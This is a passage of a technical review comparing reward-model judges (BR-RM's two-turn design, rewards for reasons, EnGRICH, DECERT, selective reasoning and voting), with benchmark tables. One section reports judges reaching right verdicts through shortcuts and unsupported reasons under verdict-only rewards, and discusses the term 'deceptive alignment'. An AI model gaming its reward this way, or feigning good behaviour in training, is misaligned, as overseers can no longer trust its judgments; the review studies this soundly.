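The two versions would train different judges. If turn 1 shares the verdict's reward, training makes the criteria and issue lists that lead to correct verdicts more common. If turn 1 earns only a format reward, it gets no direct training signal once the format is right, and its choice of criteria can improve only because both turns use the same model. The text states explicitly which reward turn 1 gets, and it probably describes what Jiao and colleagues did.

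Even a shared reward is a noisy signal for turn 1. Suppose good notes lead to the right verdict 80% of the time and poor notes 60% of the time, and half the traces have good notes. A fifth of the traces with good notes then end in a wrong verdict and receive an advantage of about −1.53. The average advantage is +0.22 for good notes and −0.22 for poor notes. The judge can learn from this difference, but only slowly.

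### Rewards that did worse

Jiao and colleagues tried three other reward designs. With the reward described above, the 14-billion-parameter BR-RM averages 84.2% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB.

Removing the format check lowered the average by 0.9 points to 83.3%, and by 0.5 points for the smaller model. Without the check, the judge started to write very little and go straight to its answer. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the check provides essential structure, although these losses are modest for a judge that had started to skip its reasoning. They don't report how much less reasoning the judge wrote.

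The average fell to 82.5% when the judge was trained to predict graded scores. It predicted how strongly people preferred one response, on HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3, and received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the true score. The problem is that a wrong verdict can receive the same reward as a right one. If the true score is +1, predictions of +3 and −1 are both off by two points, but only +3 picks the right winner. The other datasets record only a winner, so Jiao and colleagues assigned those pairs an arbitrary strength of 2.

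Adding a separate reward for turn 1 lowered the average the most, to 79.9%. Jiao and colleagues calculated this reward as the difference between the judge's reward with and without turn 1. This nearly doubled the computation and gave a sparse, noisy signal, presumably because the difference is zero unless turn 1 changes the verdict. Hu and colleagues had more success with CE-RM, which rewards a list of criteria using numerical scores from repeated evaluations. The result from Jiao and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence against their way of estimating turn 1's value than against rewarding the choice of criteria at all.

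### What each dataset adds

Jiao and colleagues also retrained the judge with one dataset missing at a time. The table shows the larger model.

| Training data | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four sets | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
| Without HelpSteer3 | 91.5 | 84.4 | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Without Skywork | 91.3 | 85.1 | 69.7 | 82.0 |
| Without maths pairs | 91.5 | 85.0 | 72.6 | 83.0 |
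| Without code pairs | 91.8 | 85.4 | 74.0 | 83.7 |

The two broad sets have the largest effect, mostly on RMB. Jiao and colleagues attribute Skywork's five-point effect there to its safety data, which the other three sets lack. The effect of the maths pairs is harder to explain. Removing them lowered the RMB score by 2.1 points but the RM-Bench score by only 0.9, even though maths is one of RM-Bench's four domains, so they seem to teach something more general than checking calculations. The code pairs have little effect, perhaps because HelpSteer3 also contains code, and without repeat runs a half-point difference could be chance.

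### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

A pairwise judge chooses between only two verdicts, so it is often right by luck. Suppose a judge works out the better response in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. It will be right in about 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be guesses. GRPO gives those lucky traces the same positive advantage as the sound ones. Training on maths problems has much less of this noise, because a guess among thousands of possible answers is rarely correct.

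*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026) estimates how often judges reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. It counts a critique as flawed if it does not match the human annotators' critique, so one that identified a real fault the annotators had missed would also count as flawed. On pairs from HelpSteer3, the critique was flawed in 26% of right verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On maths problems, right answers almost never came with invalid solutions.

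Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured the same gap reason by reason. They had GPT-5 split the annotators' explanations for 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate, concrete reasons, between three and seven per pair. The judge lists its own five main reasons, and another model matches the two lists one to one, giving each match a score from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovers:

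$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

where $S_k$ is the total match score for pair $k$ and $H_k$ is the set of human reasons. The one-to-one rule stops a judge from covering several human reasons with one vague remark.

In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Response A never mentioned the name and, by the annotators' count of characters, exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose Response B, as people had. o3 counted characters, noticed the missing name and recovered three of the four human reasons, while o3-mini praised B's emoji and clear labels and recovered none. Across the whole test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost half that of o3. The best models reached only about 40% on rationale consistency.

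Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", but their evidence is of a judge taking shortcuts. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to protect different goals of its own, and their experiments don't test for that.

Training on verdicts alone made the judge rely more on shortcuts. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% in the base model to 21.1%, while the reward for correct verdicts rose about as much as it did for a judge also trained to give good reasons. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues conclude that training reduces careful checking because it takes more work and hardly affects the reward. They tested a single-pass judge. BR-RM's format would probably block the crudest shortcuts, since it requires a list of issues for each response, but the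 judge can still fill those lists with vague complaints or write "None identified".

### Adding the rewards or multiplying them

Wang and colleagues reward reasons with average precision, a measure from search engines that favours relevant results near the top of a list. If $m_k$ is 1 when the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match, then

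$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_k P_k\, m_k, \qquad R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match two of them. The reward for reasons is $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If the same two matches came fourth and fifth in the list, it would be only $(1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16$.

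RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, adds the two rewards instead. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus of $\lambda$ (at most 1) if the main points of the judge's critique match the human critique with an F1 score above 0.5.

The choice matters when the judge has a good reason that no annotator wrote down. Suppose that only three of the five right traces in the earlier group of eight give matching reasons. For the product, assume those three score 0.5 each for their reasons and the other two right traces score 0. The advantages are then:

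| Trace | Verdict only | Sum ($\lambda = 1$) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right verdict, matching reasons | +0.77 | +1.15 | +1.29 |
| Right verdict, other reasons | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Wrong verdict | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.77 |

The product gives a right verdict with unmatched reasons the same reward as a wrong verdict, which is harsh if the human list is incomplete. The sum neither encourages nor discourages the same trace. Both rewards also improve on rewarding verdicts alone, because the judge can still learn from a group of eight right verdicts if some of the reasons are better than others.

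Neither method rewards good reasons when the verdict is wrong. When the RM-NLHF team tried rewarding reasons in such cases, accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

The product worked well in the controlled comparison by Wang and colleagues. They trained two models from the same data, changing only the reward.

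| Base model and reward | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Rationale consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 | – |
| Qwen3-14B, product | 86.7 | 79.1 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, product | 87.1 | 82.0 | – |
| Judge in the consistency test, verdict only | – | – | 21.1% |
| Judge in the consistency test, product | – | – | 37.2% |

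The gains on JudgeBench are the most convincing because its labels depend on objective correctness, not on what annotators happened to mention. The gain in rationale consistency is less convincing because the training and test reasons both came from HelpSteer3. On creative writing, with new annotators, the judge's rationale consistency was 25.3%, only slightly above the base model's 23.9%. But training on verdicts alone had lowered it to 16.8%, so rewarding reasons at least prevented that decline.

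The 14-billion-parameter judge also scored slightly higher on RM-Bench than BR-RM-14B, which has the same base model and scored 85.9%. This shows that a single-pass judge can reach that level, but because the training data differ, it doesn't show whether better reasons help more than a second turn.

Wang and colleagues also used their 30-billion-parameter judges to train a chat model. The model scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard v2 when trained with the product-trained judge, and 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only judge.

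### When most pairs have no critique

The product needs human reasons for every training pair, but most preference datasets contain only labels. RM-NLHF reports that rewarding reasons on pairs with critiques and only verdicts on the rest did worse than rewarding only verdicts throughout. It suggests that the two kinds of reward conflicted.

A second model, MetaRM, learns from the pairs with human critiques to predict the reward a judge's critique would earn, then supplies that reward for pairs without them. MetaRM has to keep learning during the judge's training, because a fixed version started out about as accurate but got steadily worse as the judge's writing changed.

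The reward for critiques improved accuracy by less than the paper reports. For 7-billion-parameter judges, the paper gives an average over seven benchmarks of 64.8% with the reward and 61.6% without it. But the seven scores behind the 64.8% figure average 63.4%, which reduces the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9. Accuracy still rose on all seven benchmarks.

A single predicted number does not tell the judge which points it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep that information. Their training set has 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 have human critiques. From these critiques, a helper model learns to write key points that a good assessment of a given pair should cover, and it then writes them for the other 48,000 pairs too. A verifier labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the three counts, the score is

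$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that gets three of five key points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted both of the other points, it would have scored 0.75, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. As in RM-NLHF, the judge receives a reward of 1 plus a weighted bonus for this score if its verdict is right, and no reward otherwise.

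The key points also help when every trace in a group reaches the wrong verdict and the judge would learn nothing from plain GRPO. Li and colleagues show the judge the labelled key points from one of its failed critiques, but not the right verdict, and have it try again. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one. This resembles BR-RM's second turn, since the judge reassesses the responses using notes. But the notes come from another model, and the judge has them only in training, while in use it makes a single pass.

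Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with the two earlier methods on the same base models. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| GRPO on verdicts | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Product of rewards (Wang and colleagues) | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this rerun, the earlier methods gained almost nothing over ordinary GRPO. The comparison puts the product of rewards at a disadvantage, because that method could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, a fifth of the data. It still roughly matched ordinary GRPO. RM-NLHF didn't have this limit, so its result is a more serious failure to replicate, though researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

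The judge's performance depended heavily on the quality of the key points. EnGRICH normally keeps training the helper model alongside the judge. When Li and colleagues stopped training the helper, the Gemma judge's average fell to 66.7%, lower than GRPO achieved with no key points. When they instead removed the bonus for covering key points, the average was 68.2%, and the share of right verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%.

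### Scoring reasons without a human example

Human critiques are expensive, and matching one does not prove that an argument is sound. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, a different team from the one behind Support Vector Rubrics, therefore use none. Their method, DECERT, has the judge write observations about both responses under each criterion, name a winner for the criterion, and then decide. Other models score the result on three qualities:

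- **Soundness:** whether the claims are true and the conclusions follow from them. A conclusion built on a false claim loses credit too.
- **Coverage:** whether the judge addressed the important issues, which an analyser lists in advance from the prompt and responses.
- **Decision support:** whether the verified findings are enough to justify the verdict.

Decision support is calculated as if every criterion the judge leaves out counted against its verdict. For code and science questions, DECERT gives correctness a weight of 0.40, instruction-following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If the judge establishes only that Response A wins on correctness, the other criteria could all favour B, so the worst-case margin for A is $0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20$. DECERT rescales this to a score of 0.40 out of 1. If the judge also establishes a tie on instruction-following, the margin becomes $0.40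 - 0.35 = 0.05$ and the score 0.525.

The overall quality score is the geometric mean of the three scores, so one very low score drags it down. In one example, the question was how many hours light takes to travel $7.15 \times 10^{12}$ metres. Response A correctly answered 6.62 hours, while Response B made a conversion error and concluded about five minutes. Two judgments preferred A, so a reward based only on the verdict would be the same for both. The judgment that identified the conversion error had a quality score of 0.98. The other, which called B's five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A mainly for its presentation, scored 0.49.

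Sun and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. They first collect eight judgments per pair of responses from GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B and train the judge to imitate the best ones. DPO then raises the probability of a better judgment relative to a worse one. A judgment with the right verdict always ranks above one with the wrong verdict. In about 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs, both verdicts are right but their reasons have clearly different scores.

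The Qwen3-8B judge scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench when trained with DECERT, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% when trained on verdicts alone. Both versions are fairly weak judges (BR-RM-8B scores 85.0% on RM-Bench), so the gains may not carry over to stronger ones. DECERT also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 53.6% in the base model to 62.9%, although the training included no swapped pairs.

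Sun and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether the stated reasons depend on the responses. They edited one response to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's assessment changed with it. The assessment of a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B changed 65% of the time before training and 89% afterwards. They acknowledge that even this test cannot establish that the written reasons produced the model's verdict.

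It is doubtful that models can score reasons reliably without a human example. The RM-NLHF team hand-labelled 49 critiques as right or wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 73% of the labels when it judged the critiques unaided, and 92% when it compared them with the main points of a human critique. DECERT breaks the task into smaller checks, which helps with some faults. When Sun and colleagues planted flaws in good judgments, DECERT's score dropped for 90% of the judgments with invented evidence and 92% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67% of those with a key issue removed. GPT-4o mini, the analyser that lists the important issues, found only 29% of the issues that people had named.

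### Applying this to two turns

| Method | Human critiques | Generated material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of rewards | Every training pair | Separate reasons extracted from the critiques |
| RM-NLHF | Some pairs | Predicted rewards for the other pairs |
| EnGRICH | 12,000 of 60,000 pairs | Key points for every pair |
| DECERT | None | Important issues, and checks of each claim |

None of the four teams tested its method on a two-turn judge. ReflectRM has a second stage and trains on pairs of analyses, but it ranks them by their verdicts, so it cannot learn to prefer the better reasoned of two analyses that both choose the right response.

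BR-RM would be a natural candidate because it already trains on HelpSteer3, which includes the human critiques, and its first turn produces a list of issues that another model could match against them. This would give the first turn a separate reward without the erratic estimate that Jiao and colleagues tried.

It is hard to decide what to reward in each turn. Turn 1 is supposed to flag possible issues that turn 2 can dismiss, so penalizing every false flag would make the judge too cautious. Rewarding turn 1 only for the real issues it finds would encourage the judge to flag too much. When RM-NLHF scored critiques by recall, the judge learned to list as many faults as it could, and its benchmark accuracy fell. DECERT's scoring would also need to change, because it counts every criterion the judge leaves out as possible evidence against the verdict, and BR-RM leaves out most criteria by design.

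## Two passes compared with one

BR-RM generates text twice for every pair of responses it compares. To justify the extra computation, Jiao and colleagues present accuracy scores on three benchmarks and a study of how judges use their tokens. They also tested versions of BR-RM with parts of the design removed, and those tests are better evidence about the second turn than any comparison with other judges.

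### Where the tokens go

The main evidence for judgment diffusion is the share of tokens that went to each criterion on RM-Bench. On code, about 25% of RRM-32B's tokens went to Implementation Capability, while more than 75% of BR-RM's went to Implementation Capability and Computational Precision combined. On chat, over 70% of BR-RM's tokens went to Information Accuracy and Logical Reasoning.

Both judges had the same limit of 16,384 tokens, which Jiao and colleagues describe as a fixed budget. But either judge can stop well short of the limit, and the paper reports shares of the output without its length. Suppose RRM writes 2,000 tokens about a pair of programs and BR-RM writes 600. Of those tokens, RRM would use 500 on implementation alone, while BR-RM would use 450 on two criteria. RRM would look less focused even though it had written more about the implementation.

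The choice of cases also made it easier for BR-RM to focus on the right criteria. The samples included chat cases that depend on facts and logic, and code cases that depend on subtle bugs. BR-RM's focus on those criteria shows that it can choose the right ones when they are clear, but not whether it could do so when they are harder to identify.

A larger share of tokens does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, and nobody checked whether RRM makes more mistakes on the pairs where it spreads its tokens most thinly. RM-Bench allows an indirect test. If diffusion lets style decide the verdict, a focused judge should lose less accuracy when the wrong response has the more elaborate style. RRM-32B's accuracy falls from 90.7% when style favours the correct response to 76.3% when it favours the wrong one, and BR-RM-14B's falls from 92.0% to 77.6%. Both lose 14.4 points, so BR-RM-14B is slightly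 more accurate but just as sensitive to style. The 8-billion-parameter BR-RM loses 15.6 points.

### The headline scores

| Judge | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RRM-32B | 91.2 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 81.7 |
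| BR-RM-8B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| BR-RM-14B | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 |

BR-RM-14B had the highest average of all the judges in the comparison. It beat RRM, which is more than twice its size, by 0.9 points on RewardBench, 1.9 on RM-Bench and 4.7 on RMB.

The two judges differ in their starting models and training data as well as in the number of turns. BR-RM starts from Qwen3, while RRM starts from an older Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. According to *Reward Reasoning Model*, RRM was trained on the Skywork pairs, pairs labelled by GPT-4o and questions with checkable answers. Unlike BR-RM, it was not trained on HelpSteer3.

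The HelpSteer3 training data could account for most of BR-RM's lead. When Jiao and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter BR-RM without it, the model scored within half a point of RRM on all three benchmarks. Matching a 32-billion-parameter judge is still impressive for a 14-billion-parameter one, but the newer base model may explain that just as well as the second turn does.

RRM's score on RM-Bench is also uncertain. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 85.4% instead of 84.0%, which would cut BR-RM's lead there to half a point.

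### Removing parts of the design

Jiao and colleagues compared the full BR-RM with three reduced versions. One merges both turns into a single instruction, so the judge chooses criteria, lists issues and decides in one generation. Another keeps two turns, but the judge does not choose criteria in the first and gets only a generic instruction to re-evaluate in the second. The last stops after the first turn.

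| Version | RewardBench, 14B (%) | RM-Bench, 14B (%) | RMB, 14B (%) | Average, 14B (%) | Average, 8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full BR-RM | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Both turns merged into one | 91.3 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| Second pass without conditioning | 91.3 | 84.4 | 71.9 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| First turn only | 90.9 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 81.7 | 80.0 |

The full two-turn version of BR-RM beats the merged single-pass version by about one point at both sizes. The single-pass version still beats RRM-32B by 1.6 points on average, so most of BR-RM's lead over RRM comes from something other than the second turn.

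The version without conditioning does worse than the merged one, by 0.8 points at the larger size and 0.3 at the smaller, even though it generates text twice. This is the best evidence for conditioned re-evaluation. A second pass seems to help only when it can use criteria and issues produced by the first. ReflectRM's plain second pass also lowered accuracy.

Stopping after the first turn lowers performance by 2.5 points, which Jiao and colleagues attribute to the judge giving too much weight to the small flaws it has just listed. Merging the two turns into a single generation recovers 1.6 of those points, presumably because the judge is still instructed to weigh its findings before deciding. Weighing the findings therefore seems to matter more than doing so in a separate turn.

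Jiao and colleagues attribute the one-point gain from the separate turn to the fact that a single pass has to choose criteria, find errors and decide all at once. The gain may also come from the full version writing more, but they don't report how much each version wrote.

They also don't state whether they retrained each version. They list the versions under "prompting strategy" in their full results, so they may only have changed the prompts of a finished BR-RM. In that case, the merged version used a format it wasn't trained on, and the one-point gain probably overstates the value of a second turn. If they did retrain each version, the comparison is fairer.

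### Whether one point could be chance

The nine comparisons for each RM-Bench prompt involve the same question and the same error, so a cautious estimate counts each of the 1,327 prompts only once. At an accuracy of 86%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{1327}} \approx 0.0095$$

or about one percentage point. If all nine comparisons were independent, it would be 0.3 points, and the true value is probably somewhere in between. The difference between two judges can be less noisy than this suggests, because they often fail on the same prompts. On the other hand, RM-Bench gives its four domains equal weight whatever their size, which makes the overall score noisier.

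Scores also vary between training runs. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained the same scalar reward model five times with different random seeds. Its overall RM-Bench score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about one point. The 14-billion-parameter BR-RM leads its merged version on RM-Bench by 0.7 points, so that result alone could easily be due to chance.

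The results are stronger evidence when taken together, because the full version wins on all three benchmarks at both sizes. Six wins out of six would happen by chance only once in 64 tries if the results were independent, but they are not, because each model produces three of the scores. The RMB results are the most convincing. The second turn adds 1.4 points for the larger model and 1.8 for the smaller, and the sampling error is only about a third of a point because RMB has more than 18,000 pairs. The benefit is probably real, but repeated training runs are needed to confirm it.

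### More turns and longer waits

Jiao and colleagues also trained versions of the 14-billion-parameter model with one, three and four turns, repeating the rethinking step in the extra turns. Accuracy peaked at two turns on all three benchmarks. The researchers suggest that with more turns, the judge may lose track of the original context as well as invent faults.

Training may also be part of the reason. If the longer versions also gave every turn the reward for the final verdict, an early turn's reward would depend on more later text, and these versions might need more training to do as well. The peak therefore shows that two turns work best under this recipe, but a third might help under another.

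The next table shows the time per comparison on two Nvidia H100 processors.

| Judge | Type | Seconds | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 0.25 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-7B | One pass | 5.1 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | One pass | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| BR-RM-8B | Two turns | 9.5 | 82.6 |
| BR-RM-14B | Two turns | 15.9 | 84.2 |

Jiao and colleagues report that BR-RM-8B is faster and more accurate than the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. They conclude that a second pass is a better use of computation than a larger model. But the two judges have different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second pass. BR-RM-8B takes almost twice as long as the RM-R1 of similar size. They did not report the time for BR-RM's merged version, which would be the most useful figure.

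The gap in speed with scalar models is much larger. BR-RM-14B takes about eight minutes to run a knockout tournament among 32 responses one comparison at a time, or about 80 seconds if it runs the comparisons within each of the five rounds in parallel. The 70-billion-parameter scalar model takes at most eight seconds to score all 32 responses in sequence.

### Reasoning only when unsure

BR-RM runs both turns even when one response is obviously better. Judges that first make a quick guess can save the longer assessment for harder pairs.

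The judge in *CAMEL* begins with a verdict of a single token, A or B. Its confidence is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two:

$$c = |\log P(A) - \log P(B)|$$

The judge stops if $c$ is at least 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.3% for the preferred response. Otherwise it writes a short reflection and gives a final verdict. In training, every pair appears twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B, so the judge cannot get the reward just by repeating its first verdict.

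CAMEL is an unusually close comparison for BR-RM because both start from Qwen3-14B and train on the same Skywork, code and maths sets, though CAMEL does not train on HelpSteer3. CAMEL evaluates responses in one generation, using five fixed criteria: safety, accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness and helpfulness. When it always reflects, it scores 92.8% on RewardBench and 84.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 91.5% and 84.4% for BR-RM-14B trained without HelpSteer3.

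On these two benchmarks, choosing criteria and taking a separate second turn brought no visible advantage. However, the training recipes differ, since CAMEL learns from labelled verdicts before reinforcement learning. CAMEL was also not tested on RMB, where BR-RM's second turn helped most.

Reflection adds 9.4 points to CAMEL's accuracy on RM-Bench, whereas a second pass without conditioning did not help BR-RM. The likely reason is that CAMEL gives its first verdict without written reasoning, so its reflection is a first round of reasoning rather than a second assessment.

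Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, built a similar judge, F/S-RM, on smaller Qwen3 models. They first trained it to choose A or B with its first token, using a loss like that of a scalar reward model. They then used GRPO to train it to reason whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt. In use, F/S-RM makes a fast guess and measures its confidence in two ways:

$$C^I = |P(A) - P(B)|, \qquad C^T = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t \in T} \log P(t)$$

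Here $T$ is the set of the 20 most probable tokens other than A and B. $C^I$ is low when the judge gives A and B similar probabilities, and $C^T$ is low when it gives noticeable probability to tokens that are not verdicts. F/S-RM reasons at length only if both values fall below their averages for correct guesses in the training data.

| F/S-RM-8B | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
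| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast guess only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Always reasons | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Reasons when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 |
| Tokens saved when it reasons only if unsure | 39.1 | 22.3 | 6.2 |

Selective reasoning barely lowered accuracy and reduced the average time per case from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100. The saving was smallest on JudgeBench, where few pairs are easy. Accuracy held up partly because reasoning can also introduce errors. On RM-Bench, it corrected 952 wrong guesses but overturned 331 right ones.

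F/S-RM-8B and BR-RM-8B have the same base model. When F/S-RM-8B always reasons, it is a single-pass judge, and it scores 3.2 points higher than BR-RM-8B on RM-Bench after training on only 20,000 pairs. The two scores may not be comparable, but if they are, this result is strong evidence against the need for a second pass.

Wu and colleagues report 7,962 right and wrong verdicts on RM-Bench, or six per prompt, while the full benchmark has nine comparisons per prompt. Their counts for RewardBench and JudgeBench come to exactly two per pair, presumably one for each order of the responses, so the six verdicts on RM-Bench could be three pairs judged in both orders. If those are the three pairs with matching styles, the comparable score for BR-RM-8B is 87.3%, and F/S-RM leads by only 0.9 points.

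The training recipe also had a large effect on the 8-billion-parameter F/S-RM. Without the first stage of training on fast guesses, it scored 83.4% on RM-Bench when it reasoned, 4.8 points lower than with that stage. The 4-billion-parameter F/S-RM, however, scored half a point higher on RM-Bench without it. Merging BR-RM's two turns lowered its score by far less than 4.8 points.

### Voting as an alternative

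A developer can also use extra computation to run a judge several times and combine the results. For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues shuffle the responses before each run to reduce position bias, then add up the scores. If three runs give Response A 7, 8 and 6 and Response B 8, 6 and 5, A wins by 21 to 19.

They also trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that reads the principles and critique from each run and predicts whether that run's result is correct. The vote then counts only the half of the runs with the highest predictions. The meta reward model provides a kind of second pass, because it assesses the judge's first assessment, but it writes no text.

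| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Overall accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One run, most probable token at each step | 69.9 |
| One run with random sampling | 67.9 |
| 8 votes | 70.6 |
| 32 votes | 71.0 |
| 8 runs, filtered by the meta reward model | 72.0 |
| 32 runs, filtered by the meta reward model | 72.8 |

The scores are averages over RewardBench, RMB and two sets from another benchmark, PPE. A developer who could run the model only once would pick the most probable token at each step. Compared with that, 32 votes add 1.1 points on average but nothing on RMB, and the meta reward model adds another 1.8 points to the average. Liu and colleagues report a larger gain of 3.1 points from 32 votes because they compare with one random run.

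DeepSeek-GRM gained more from writing principles than from voting. Without principles, it scored 67.5% in a single run, 2.4 points lower than with them. It writes its principles and its critique in the same generation, so this gain doesn't require a second turn.

A separate second turn added 0.8 points to BR-RM-14B's score on RewardBench. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports a similar gain from voting for the 32-billion-parameter RRM judge, which rose from 91.2% to 91.9% with 16 votes, but the second turn took far fewer generations. The 7-billion-parameter RRM judge gained more from 16 votes, rising from 82.2% to 84.8%.

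Voting brings such small gains because it reduces random errors but makes consistent errors more likely. If a judge picks the right response in a pair 60% of the time, three independent votes raise the chance of a correct majority to 65%, and 15 votes raise it to 79%. But if the judge is right only 40% of the time, three votes lower the chance to 35%, and 15 votes lower it to 21%. A second turn could in principle correct a consistent error if the notes from the first turn help the judge see it.

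No published study appears to compare two turns with voting on the same judge at equal compute. The obvious experiment would be to sample judgments from BR-RM's merged version until they had used as many tokens as the full version, then take a vote. ReflectRM matched the number of generations but compared judges with different training.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models solve problems better by improving one answer step by step or by voting among separate attempts. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave five open models the same number of tokens for each method, and step-by-step improvement did better in 95.6% of the configurations they tried. But *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that voting did better on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a maths competition, especially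 with Qwen3 and the Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the model families that BR-RM and RRM are built on.

In the AIME experiment, "please re-answer" also worked better than an instruction to fix the problems the model had found in its previous answer. BR-RM's second turn, by contrast, helps only when it receives a list of issues. BR-RM is trained to use such a list, which may explain the difference.

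Voting should also help solvers more than judges. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the correct answer can win the vote even if a model gives it only 40% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. A pairwise judge can give only one wrong verdict on a pair, so all its errors are votes for that verdict.

A fair test would also have to count all the computation used. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) observes that few studies count the calls that select or check answers in the same budget as the calls that generate them. Most also measure samples, tokens or calculations instead of money. A study that counted only samples would omit the computation used by DeepSeek's meta reward model, and one that left out rereading both responses would understate the computation used in BR-RM's second turn.

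### Judges of 2026

BR-RM's lead did not last long. The table compares it with judges for which developers had published scores by June 2026.

| Judge | Design | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BR-RM-14B | Two turns | 85.9 | – |
| F/S-RM-8B | Reasons when unsure | 87.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted, no judge training | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | Retrieves criteria and tools | 91.5 | 82.1 |
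| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 92.8 | 80.0 |

Qwen3.5-27B, a general model from Alibaba, beats BR-RM-14B by 3.9 points on RM-Bench when simply prompted to act as a judge. That lead is about four times what the second turn adds to BR-RM's average. Nobody seems to have trained a two-turn judge on a model of this generation, so it is unclear whether a second turn would still add about a point.

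Skill-RM, which Chen and colleagues developed at Alibaba, gives an existing model a written procedure and a library of resources. The resources include rubrics, checklists, rules for resolving conflicting evidence, and tools, such as one that runs Python programs. The model identifies what it has to evaluate, selects the criteria that apply, and opens only the resources it needs. It records an observation and an assessment for each criterion before deciding. Like BR-RM, Skill-RM chooses criteria before it decides, but it can take many steps and check some claims by running code.

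| Qwen3.5-27B as judge | RewardBench 2 (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| All resources pasted into the prompt | 77.7 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| Python tool only | 82.7 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
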